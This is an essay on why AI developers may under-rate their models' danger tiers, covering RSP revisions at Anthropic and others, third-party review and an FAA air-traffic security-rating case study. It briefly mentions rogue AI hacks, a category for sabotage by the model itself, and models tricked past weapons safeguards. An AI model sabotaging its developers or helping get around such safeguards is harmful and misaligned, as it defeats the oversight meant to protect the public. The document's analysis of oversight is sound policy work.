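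Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. The change probably matters less for tiers than for other safety problems, because the act still covers the people who run a company's dangerous-capability tests. But it excludes contractors, who may also test models. Even a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a "specific and substantial danger," and a colleague's generous reading of an unclear test result may not amount to either.

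The California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had subpoenaed the company in an investigation that includes the Hugging Face break-in. A low rating on a model that has not yet hurt anyone is harder to detect, because it has no victim who might notice it, as a break-in does. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that even the break-in fell outside SB 53. Ten percent may therefore be too high an estimate of the chance of detecting an unpublicized low rating.

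### How honest testers can reach a low tier

The inequality describes an executive who knows the right tier and chooses a lower one. Ratings can come out low without anyone doing that.

Suppose a model is dangerous enough for the higher tier, and the company could test it in three set-ups. They differ in the tasks, the software tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets, and an expert could defend any of them. In each set-up, the model has a 30 percent chance of scoring below the threshold. If the results are independent, the chance that it reaches the threshold in all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so the chance that it scores below the threshold in at least one is about 66 percent.

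How often the model gets the wrong tier depends on how the company combines the results.

| Rule for choosing the tier | Chance that the dangerous model gets the lower tier |
|---|---|
| Lower tier only if all three readings are low | 3 percent |
| Follow the majority | 22 percent |
| Use one set-up chosen in advance | 30 percent |
| Lower tier if any reading is low | 66 percent |

No company would write down the last rule, but its staff can follow it without noticing. Suppose the first test gives a high reading. That would mean delay, so they look hard for mistakes and find a plausible one, such as test questions that leaked into the training data. They fix it by switching to the second set-up, and if that also gives a high reading, they examine it just as hard and move to the third. When a reading comes out low, nobody has a reason to look for mistakes, and the testing stops. Even if every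 correction is justified, the dangerous model still ends up in the lower tier 66 percent of the time.

Real set-ups are rarely independent, because a weakness in one often affects the others. If the set-ups always gave the same result, the chance of a low reading would stay at 30 percent however many the staff tried. With three set-ups, most real cases probably fall between 30 and 66 percent. With five independent set-ups, the chance rises to 83 percent.

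A company could avoid this bias by choosing the set-up before anyone sees a result, or by reporting every test it ran. OpenAI's practice of setting scores in advance helps, but its "holistic judgment" still allows the same bias. Always using the highest reading would rate some harmless models too high. If a harmless model had a 30 percent chance of a false alarm in each set-up, it would be placed in the higher tier 66 percent of the time.

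Commercial pressure can also affect which tests get built. Anton Leicht's *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy* lists "structural incentives favouring less helpful evals" among the threats to such testing. A company that never builds a demanding test avoids the inconvenient results it might produce.

### Five ways to avoid the cost of a higher tier

Gallagher sorts the behavior of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic into evading rules, ignoring them and changing them. A finer division is useful because auditors would need different evidence for each kind of avoidance.

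An auditor would have most trouble proving that a company had favored the lower tier when the evidence was ambiguous. OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. If novices with the model complete 40 percent of a laboratory task and novices without it complete 30 percent, two honest experts could disagree about whether the help was meaningful. If a company chooses the lower tier in every such case, each decision may look reasonable, and an auditor would see signs of bias only by looking at the decisions together.

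A company can also divide a system into parts that each rate low. Under the high-water mark rule, a federal system takes the rating of its highest-impact component, so its owner can lower the rating by drawing the system's boundary to leave that component out. Sometimes the division is real, but at other times the owner rates five databases separately even though an intruder could combine them. An AI company does something similar when it tests a model alone and then sells it with search tools, a code editor and the ability to direct other copies of itself. The model alone may be below the threshold while the complete product is above it.

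The third way to keep a tier too low is to leave a model's rating unchanged after the model changes. Suppose a company makes five updates, each of which raises a model's score on a hacking test by 10 percent. No single update looks large enough to need a new rating, but together they raise the score by 61 percent. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a change is substantial. To detect the total change, an outsider would have to compare the latest version with the last one the company rated, rather than with the version just before it.

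A company can also avoid a higher tier by redefining or narrowing the threshold, in which case its rating may be correct under the new wording. It could raise the required score, or decide that hacking ability counts only if the model can also work unsupervised for a week. Some changes of this kind are improvements, but their timing can help show whether the company made them to avoid a higher tier. A company has less to gain from narrowing a definition a year before any model approaches it than from doing so the month before a release.

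Finally, a company can assign the right tier without putting adequate safeguards in place. It might announce the higher tier, which makes it look responsible, and then install filters that a moderately skilled user can get around, or promise the required security by a date after the release. This is not strictly under-classification, because the model has the right label, but the public still gets only the protection of the lower tier. An auditor has to test the safeguards as well as the model to detect it.

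### Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic

The best direct evidence of the incentive is Holden Karnofsky's February 2026 explanation of why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting of the policy version that removed the commitment. Gallagher calls his explanation the most revealing account of why voluntary commitments weaken.

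Staff generally understood that the levels above ASL-3, which were still loosely defined, would require protection against state-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant abilities in weapons and AI research within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build this security in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

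Staff therefore knew what a high rating would mean. Karnofsky wrote that declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could be "extremely damaging to the company," with little visible benefit to the public, because competitors would carry on. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, and there was similar pressure to declare that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

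Karnofsky said of Anthropic, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls," so the account is evidence that the company faced pressure, but not that it set a wrong tier. Karnofsky had spent a year arguing for the new policy and cited the pressure as a reason to adopt it, which might have encouraged overstatement. Loyalty to the company might also have made Karnofsky judge its decisions kindly. But few employees publicly describe this sort of pressure at a company where they still work, and the admission was unflattering to Anthropic.

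Karnofsky's examples from ASL-3 suggest that the pressure to rate a model too low depends on how demanding the higher tier's protections are. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company could have defended the lower tier but chose the higher one. The main safeguard, making the model hard to trick into helping with weapons, was difficult but possible, and Karnofsky credits the policy with getting busy teams across the company to build it.

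Anthropic employees disagreed about what the security half of ASL-3 required. Some thought the company had to stop even technically skilled insiders with authorized access from stealing a model, while others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders. Karnofsky considered the broader requirement unrealistic in the time available. He thought the company probably met the narrower one even without some of the measures it had worked hardest on, such as limits on how fast data could leave its network. If employees can disagree this much about what a tier requires, a company under pressure can choose the easier reading without breaking any rule that an outsider could identify.

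The difference between ASL-3 and the higher levels fits the inequality. ASL-3 required a great deal of engineering work from Anthropic, while the next level could have taken it years. On the illustrative figures above, a one-year delay would cost about $1.7 billion. With a 10 percent chance of detection, a low rating would be profitable unless the company stood to lose at least $17 billion if caught. Both figures are underestimates, because a company that stood still for a year would lose existing customers as well as new revenue. The incentive to rate low is therefore likely to be strongest for the most dangerous models.

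### Earlier predictions

Supporters of responsible scaling policies doubted from the beginning that the policies would be enough. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) argued that good policies could dramatically reduce risk, but did not consider voluntary adoption a substitute for regulation.

Gallagher recounts that in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their scaling policies "once they become inconvenient." They argued that frontier models require enormous investment, and that investors and suppliers of computing power will not keep funding a company that may decline to sell the result, so even a company founded for safety must behave much like one that maximizes profit. They pointed to OpenAI's board, which removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 and reversed itself within days, when Microsoft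 stood ready to hire much of the staff. They also observed that Meta had published no scaling policy, with no apparent harm to its business, which is a reason to doubt that concern for reputation will deter companies from rating their models too low.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment 19 months later supports the prediction. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that it could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead." Hermle and Leicht also expected companies to discard the policies easily, but Karnofsky describes a long, laborious process that began in February 2025. Anthropic also kept its ASL-3 protections. Hermle and Leicht's argument probably applies better to commitments that could stop a company's growth than to safeguards it can afford. A company well ahead of its rivals also has some room to give up profit if its leaders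 want to.

### Someone else must set or confirm the tier

The remedy most of these critics favor is third-party tiering, an arrangement in which someone other than the developer assigns or confirms a model's tier. (Karnofsky draws a different lesson, that a high rating should have fewer automatic consequences.)

*Responsible Scaling*, an early proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended that a government body such as NIST, or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, eventually write standard thresholds for all companies. These would stop a company from moving its own threshold, but the company could still decide whether its model had crossed the standard one.

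Gallagher wants outsiders to write the standards as well as check compliance, as in US financial accounting, where a private board of experts supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission writes the standards. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would set the desired outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. This partly answers Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI. Gallagher agrees with Ball that legislators probably shouldn't write technical standards, but denies that the companies are the only alternative.

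Politicians have begun to adopt the idea. On November 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory third-party oversight, state power to shut down AI systems in an emergency, and a cap on AI systems that improve themselves (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The oversight would go well beyond the voluntary assessments that California approved in September. The state may not have enough qualified assessors yet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem."

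The outside body's powers would matter as much as its independence. Suppose it reviews every rating and catches four out of five of those that are too low. If it can only report them, the company in the earlier example would still gain from rating its model too low unless each discovery cost it at least $40 million, far more than SB 53 allows. If the body must approve the tier before release, it doesn't need a large fine, because a rejected rating never takes effect and so saves the company nothing. It would still need access to later updates, authority over the thresholds and permission to test the safeguards, or the company could avoid the cost of the higher tier in one of the other ways.

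## The case for attaching fewer automatic consequences to the tier

Fines and outside reviewers make it riskier for a company to rate its model too low. A third approach is to make a high rating less burdensome by attaching fewer automatic consequences to it. The company then gains less by avoiding the higher tier, which shrinks A in the inequality A > p × L.

In the earlier example, only a loss of $17 billion would deter a company from rating low to avoid a year's delay. Suppose the higher tier required only a published explanation that cost $1 million in staff time. At the same 10 percent chance of detection, a loss of $10 million would be enough. With less to lose, a company might admit what its model can do, and people could then argue openly about what should follow.

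Anthropic adopted this approach in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective February 24, 2026. GovAI reports that Anthropic justified the approach partly by the pressure to rate low that Karnofsky described, but mainly by competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It concedes that this has not happened yet.

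### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

Anthropic had described the previous version, from May 2025, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. GovAI points out that this made all the old commitments conditional in principle.

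| Under the old policy | Under version 3 |
|---|---|
| Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | No such commitment, though Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | The same, whatever competitors do |
| Security against state-backed thieves at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| A written case that misalignment risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A recommendation for the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
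| Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks covered | Neither; sabotage by the model itself is a new category |

The policy now pairs each capability threshold with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic expects to satisfy both lists for models that can help with known chemical and biological weapons. The lists differ much more for models that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that developers of those models make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that insiders up to the chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic itself plans to run experimental security projects, log all critical AI development and search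 the logs for problems, assess its models' alignment, improve its testing of safeguards and publish the results.

Anthropic kept two conditional commitments to delay. It will hold back a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's protections are weaker. Both commitments apply only to models that Anthropic itself judges to be over the threshold, or about to be, so it still has some of the old incentive to rate its models too low.

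### Redefining the AI research threshold

The old policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 replaced both with a single threshold, the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities rather than researchers' productivity.

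Under version 3.4, from July 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

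Anthropic also decided in July that the second test would not be met if AI merely offset a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal, AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate, and it is trying to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. This aim is coherent, but a company could depend on AI for half its progress without declaring anything.

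The timing of the first rewrite looks suspicious. On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult." The change probably saved the company little work, because crossing the threshold would have required a written case about misalignment, and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage that same day. The public lost more than the company gained, because it would otherwise have learned when a model could do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic itself says it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with milder consequences.

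### Risk Reports and the Safety Roadmap

In place of the automatic consequences, Anthropic now publishes two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the company publicly grades its progress on them. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to meet it. By April it had met two goals by launching its experimental security projects and finishing an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

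Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each covers all of the company's public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For each threat, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, says whether it thinks a threshold has been crossed, and explains why the benefits justify going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

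Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not properly judge its conclusions. The company decides whether the first condition is met, and its own officers, board or trust decide whether the second is. If Anthropic wrongly placed a model below the threshold, it would therefore not have to get the review most likely to catch the mistake. Since April the trust has been able to request a review in other cases, which partly fixes this problem.

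The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and described Claude Opus 4.6 as far from able to fully automate the work needed for research in key fields. METR reviewed this part of the report, although the policy did not require it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It had also treated the absence of full automation as enough to show that the risk was low. METR objected that AI could write the code, run the experiments and analyze the results while people still chose the direction of research, and that this alone could greatly speed up progress. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if Anthropic's report had been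 its only evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because, in months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic published its reasoning and an expert publicly found fault with it, which is roughly what supporters of the new approach would want. But Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. It did not veto or redact the review, and METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

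The second report came out on August 14. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also raised its estimate of the risk from automated research to "low," and disclosed a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release. According to a summary on Webull, a brokerage site, Anthropic still placed its models below the threshold but was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

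Some of the disclosures were embarrassing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lapse lasted eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) admits having been wrong to doubt that such reports would be worth much, since Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to. Mowshowitz also notes that the trust had not requested an outside review of the August report, and expects any leading lab to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

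The August ratings fit the theory that companies are more candid when a higher rating has few consequences. They are weak evidence about ratings with larger consequences, because moving from "very low" to "low" triggered no delay, while declaring the automated-research threshold crossed could still trigger one.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The old footnote about competitors was not unusual. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. DeepMind dropped its general warning about competitors in September 2025, but it may still use weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta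 applies its top tier only if a catastrophe would be impossible without "this particular model," so a rival's release could in principle move Meta's model down a tier.

The usual defense of relaxing safeguards is that strict safeguards on one model do little good if criminals can get the same help from another. Williams and colleagues find this argument intuitive but hard to apply. A company would have to establish that the other model is as capable as its own, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Companies struggle to establish how capable even their own models are, and competitors keep many of their safeguards secret.

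These clauses also reverse the incentive to rate low, because a company that can relax its safeguards when a rival's model is dangerous benefits from rating that model too high.

Even with perfect information, total risk could rise. Accidents become more common as more people use poorly protected models, and an attacker may combine two models that have different strengths. Small increases can also add up to a large one. If six companies in turn each accepted a 5 percent increase in total risk as too small to matter, the total would rise by 34 percent. Williams and colleagues add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

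Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lagged. Under version 3, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost. This avoids rewarding a company for finding fault with its rivals, but it leaves the public with less protection if no company strengthens its safeguards first.

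### Objections and GovAI's verdict

The most serious objection is that Anthropic removed the protection along with the incentive to underrate risk. GovAI, whose first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative," thinks dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously enough to lose money. If Anthropic instead called a risk unacceptable in a report and then justified deployment, that would not have the same effect.

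GovAI replies that little protection was probably lost, because it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and the footnote allowed an exception. It considers three options. Anthropic could have honored the commitment and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment but used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures, which GovAI prefers.

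Another objection is that people had relied on the commitment. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly told a critic that the policy's conditions for a pause were very clear. GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it, and understands why some people now trust the company less, but it accepts most of Anthropic's reasons for the change. Even if those reasons justify the new policy, they don't give anyone a reason to rely on the company's next promise.

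Critics also object that Anthropic still writes its own reports, sets its own goals and chooses what to redact. Anthropic answers that no well-established organizations exist for reviewing such reports. GovAI responds that the company could help create them by committing to use them. It also suggests promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level. GovAI adds that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

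GovAI's overall view became more positive as it studied the policy, mainly because the new reports cover internal models and explain decisions that other companies leave unexplained. It also prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. But it worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without also publishing the reports, and concludes that the net effect depends on how Anthropic implements the policy and how its competitors respond.

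Suppose a model is dangerous enough for the higher tier. The public's expected protection is the chance that the developer admits this, multiplied by the share of the risk that the tier's consequences remove.

| What the higher tier triggers | Chance the developer declares it | Risk removed if it does | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long pause | 20 percent | 95 percent | 19 percent |
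| Demanding but achievable safeguards | 80 percent | 60 percent | 48 percent |
| A published explanation only | 95 percent | None | None |

A company can rate a model honestly when the tier triggers nothing, but the rating protects no one unless somebody acts on it. In this example, the explanation would do as much good as the pause only if it led governments, customers or the company itself to remove a fifth of the risk. The middle row resembles ASL-3. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that making a tier's consequences easier to bear is better than removing them.

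### How to tell whether candor has improved

A larger number of high ratings would not be enough to show that attaching fewer automatic consequences makes ratings more honest, since more capable models should get higher ratings anyway. Close calls are more informative. Anthropic already chose the higher tier in one under the old policy, when it adopted ASL-3, so the new policy would have to improve on that record to support the theory. It would be good evidence if Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold crossed before outsiders had proved it, especially if the declaration delayed a release. Another policy rewrite at a convenient time for the company would count against the theory.

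With four main threats and two to four reports a year, Anthropic will publish 8 to 16 judgments annually, and probably few of them will be close calls. But choosing the lower tier in five close calls in a row would still suggest bias. If half of the close calls deserved the higher tier, an unbiased company would do this only about 3 percent of the time.

Outside reviewers could provide evidence sooner. If they saw the unredacted material, chose a rating before learning Anthropic's, and regularly reached the same one, the reports would deserve more trust. Reviewers should also find the published evidence sufficient on its own. METR did not find it sufficient in the first report.

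OpenAI provides a rough comparison because it kept the automatic consequences. Its Critical rating for Astra was burdensome, but the Hugging Face break-in had already made the danger of its models hard to deny, so the choice was fairly clear. If OpenAI also chooses the higher tier when the evidence is ambiguous, burdensome consequences distort ratings less than Anthropic assumes.

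## Air traffic control systems that were never rated high-impact

AI companies have rated their models only since 2023, too short a time to show how long a low rating can last. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, has rated its systems for much longer. The Office of Inspector General at its parent agency, the Department of Transportation (DOT OIG), first objected to the FAA's ratings in 2006, but the FAA did not move to rate any air traffic control system high-impact until 2017. In April 2026, auditors were still finding gaps in the protection of those systems.

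### Three audits and no high ratings

DOT OIG's *Information Security Program* (2006), one of the yearly audits that FISMA requires, found that the Department of Transportation was reporting its air traffic control systems as moderate-impact, contrary to instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). System owners had also rated 6 of the 14 systems in the auditors' sample too low. By then, agencies had had NIST's definitions of low, moderate and high impact for more than two years. The department promised new guidance on ratings, and the auditors decided not to tell OMB how many high-, moderate- and low-impact systems the department had.

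The next audit, DOT OIG's *Information Security Program* (2007), described the earlier air traffic ratings more fully, as a mix of low and moderate, and pointed out that NIST had used air traffic control as an example of a high-impact system. The department's chief information officer had drafted a policy requiring a high rating for systems that support the nation's critical infrastructure, which by presidential directive includes air traffic control, but the draft changed little. The FAA rated none of its nearly 100 systems for surveillance, navigation, landing, communications, weather and flight plans as high-impact.

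The agency did rate 19 other systems high-impact, most of them administrative, such as its procurement system and several office networks. Taken at face value, these ratings meant that losing the procurement system would do more harm than losing any one of the systems that track and guide aircraft. Planes can still land if the agency cannot place orders for a week, although that would be a serious problem for the agency.

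After the auditors raised the issue, the FAA's acting deputy administrator and the chief information officers of the FAA and the department agreed to have each air traffic system reviewed individually, as a key priority for fiscal year 2008. DOT OIG's *Audit of Information Security Program* (2008), published just after that year ended, reported that the FAA as a whole had 18 high-impact systems out of 264, one fewer than before. The FAA had rated 169 others moderate and 75 low, and had not rated the remaining two. The Federal Highway Administration, which does not control traffic in real time, had rated 6 of its 26 systems high.

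None of the FAA's 18 high-impact systems appears to have belonged to the Air Traffic Organization, the branch that runs air traffic control. In a 2021 summary, DOT OIG said that the branch had never used the high rating "until recently."

In 2008, DOT OIG attributed the low ratings mainly to a lack of authority. The department hadn't finished its policy on ratings, and its chief information officer had limited influence over the FAA and the department's other agencies. DOT OIG expected those agencies to keep neglecting the department's policies "unless there are management or budgeting consequences." The 2006 audit had led some agencies to raise their ratings of systems holding personal data, but it did not change the ratings of air traffic control systems.

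### The FAA's defense and the inspector general's answer

According to DOT OIG in 2007, FAA managers accepted that air traffic control as a whole would rate high, but they rated each system individually. They gave low ratings because, in their view, several systems could do similar jobs, so losing any one of them would not have a severe effect.

The inspector general answered that NIST's catalog of security controls requires agencies to consider the effect on the country, not only on one system or organization. He said the FAA should give a high rating to any air traffic control system that operates nationally if its failure would have "a negative impact."

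The second half of that answer is too strong. Almost any useful system does some harm when it fails, and FIPS 199 reserves the high rating for severe or catastrophic harm. The definitions also give the FAA's argument some support, because the harm from a failure depends on what else can do the same job. If a second radar covers the same airspace, losing the first may do very little harm.

The FAA's argument fails, however, if one event can disable several systems together. Write L(S) for the harm done when every system in the group S fails at once. The FAA asked how large L is for each system alone and took the worst case:

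rating by parts = the largest value of L({*i*}), for any single system *i*

It should have asked about C, the largest group that a single fault or a single intruder could take down:

rating by shared failure = L(C)

If every system fails separately, C contains only one system and the two ratings agree. If the systems share software, networks or data, C can be much larger, and the first method will give too low a rating.

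The high-water mark does not correct this error, because it takes the highest rating and never adds ratings together. The FAA has 22 en route centers, which direct aircraft at cruising altitude. Suppose it rated each center's main computer separately, and rated each one moderate because losing it would cause serious delays in one region. The highest of the 22 ratings would be moderate, even if a single intruder could shut down all 22 computers and stop most air travel in the country.

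### When redundancy justifies a lower rating

A spare system reduces the harm only if it can take over quickly enough. DOT OIG's *Review of FAA's Progress in Enhancing Air Traffic Control Systems Security* (2009) examined what would happen if the FAA lost a whole en route center. Of the 137 long-range radars that fed the centers, 60 sent their data to only one facility. One of these, near Memphis, covered an area half the size of Mississippi. If a radar's only facility went down, the FAA could not easily send the data anywhere else. It planned to use modems and ordinary telephone lines, but had not tested whether the signals would arrive intact.

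The FAA had also tried redirecting a voice channel from the Memphis center to its recovery site in New Jersey, and a controller there talked to a pilot. But the test relied on network connections and equipment inside the Memphis center, which was supposed to be out of action.

Outages had already disrupted flights over wide areas. The Memphis center went down for three hours in late 2007, and airlines delayed or canceled more than 500 flights in the region. In 2003, San Diego's approach control facility was out of service for 35 hours, which led to more than 700 cancellations and significant delays across the country.

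The FAA's recovery plan allowed three weeks to restore 80 percent of a lost center's capabilities. In 2004, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a research center for the FAA, had suggested that closing the New York center would cost airlines $76 million a day. At that rate, a three-week closure would cost them about $1.6 billion, not counting delays elsewhere. The FAA had never formally assessed how losing a center for three weeks would affect national air traffic.

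These figures concern whole facilities, each housing many systems, so they do not prove that losing any one system would be severe, but they show that the FAA was relying on redundancy it had not measured. In 2007 it told auditors that overlapping systems would limit the harm, but two years later it still had not worked out the national effect of losing a center or shown that its backup connections would work.

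Redundancy also fails when the main system and its spare have the same weakness. DOT OIG noted that each of the 22 en route centers used the same Host Computer. Having 22 copies helps if a fire destroys one building, but it gives little protection against a software flaw, because an attacker who learns to exploit one copy can try the same method on the others.

Shared networks create a similar problem, because one system's failure is more likely to affect others than it was when each pair of machines had its own line. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined air traffic control in *Information Security* (2015). By then, about a third of the FAA's more than 100 air traffic systems communicated through the same kind of networking technology as the internet. GAO wrote that the systems had to work together "as one integrated system of systems."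 It also found too many connections between the air traffic network and the FAA's other networks, which gave intruders more ways in.

The FAA had evidence of this danger before it made its defense. In fiscal year 2006, a security incident badly degraded service and forced the FAA to shut down part of its air traffic control systems. DOT OIG praised the FAA's investigation and cleanup but criticized the agency for telling Congress that year that there had been "no successful cyber events that significantly disabled or degraded our service."

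A backup helps much less when the main system keeps running but gives false information. If two displays show the same aircraft in different places, a controller knows something is wrong but may not know which display to believe. A backup that copies its data from the main system will also copy any errors. The FAA's reported defense concerned "losing" a system, which is a failure of availability, but a high rating for integrity alone would still make the system high-impact.

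The best-known failure came in January 2023, when a damaged database file disabled the system that sends safety notices to pilots. *Audit Finds Federal Aviation Administration Delinquent in Cybersecurity Practices* (2026), a brief from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that the FAA responded with the first nationwide ground stop since September 11, 2001, and that nearly 10,000 flights were late. The cause was a contractor's mistake rather than an attack, but an impact level depends on the harm, regardless of who caused it.

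The FAA could reasonably give a system a lower rating if it showed that another system would take over in time, that the same fault or intruder would be unlikely to disable both, and that controllers would notice false data. Some of its air traffic systems probably met these conditions, but it is much less likely that all of them did.

### From 61 high-impact systems to 45

In August 2017, almost eleven years after the first audit finding, the FAA told managers in the Air Traffic Organization that it was raising 61 systems from low or moderate impact to high. According to DOT OIG's *Audit Initiated of FAA’s System Security Re-Categorizations*, many system owners appealed in January 2018 to a board the FAA had set up to hear them. When the board finished, 50 of the systems were rated high-impact, and the owners had kept the other 11, or 18 percent, out of the top tier.

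The appeals matter because the owners would have had to pay for the extra controls, but there are two possible explanations for the successful ones. The owners may have shown the board that the FAA had raised some ratings too far. Or the board, whose members the FAA chose, may have spared some of its colleagues an expensive upgrade. The inspector general's announcement does not give the owners' arguments or the number of appeals, so it is unclear whether the eleven successes were most of the appeals or only a small share.

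By August 2021, the number of high-impact systems had fallen again, to 45, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General finds weaknesses with FAA’s security controls for high-impact systems*. The inspector general's public summaries do not explain the drop of five. The FAA might have retired or merged some systems, or lowered their ratings after further review, and these possibilities have very different implications for safety.

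Even after the correction, most air traffic systems were rated below high. About a third would be in the top tier, based on the 138 systems covered by a 2024 GAO review that FDD cites. If the current ratings are sound, both sides in 2007 were partly right. The FAA rated no systems high when it should have rated dozens that way, but it did not need to rate every part of air traffic control high.

### Missing protections after the correction

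The inspector general checked in 2021 and again in 2026 whether the FAA had installed the controls that go with the high rating.

Outsiders can learn little from the 2021 audit. The department judged that the report contained sensitive security information, and HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that much of it was redacted. According to HSToday, the audit concluded that the FAA was taking steps to rate its systems properly but that risks would remain until it put the high-impact controls in place. The auditors also found that the FAA was not holding system owners responsible for fixing weaknesses in those controls. The FAA accepted all six recommendations. DOT OIG lists two of them as still open but redacts their contents, so the public cannot tell what the FAA has left undone.

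Secrecy is reasonable, since a list of unprotected air traffic systems would help an attacker. But it also means nobody outside the government can check whether the FAA chose the right systems.

The inspector general's next audit, dated April 1, 2026, found that the FAA had not fully implemented 1,836 of the 16,245 controls required for the 45 systems, or 11.3 percent, according to AIN's *Govt Watchdog Finds Security Gaps in Key ATC Systems* (2026). On average, about 41 of the 361 controls for each system were missing or incomplete.

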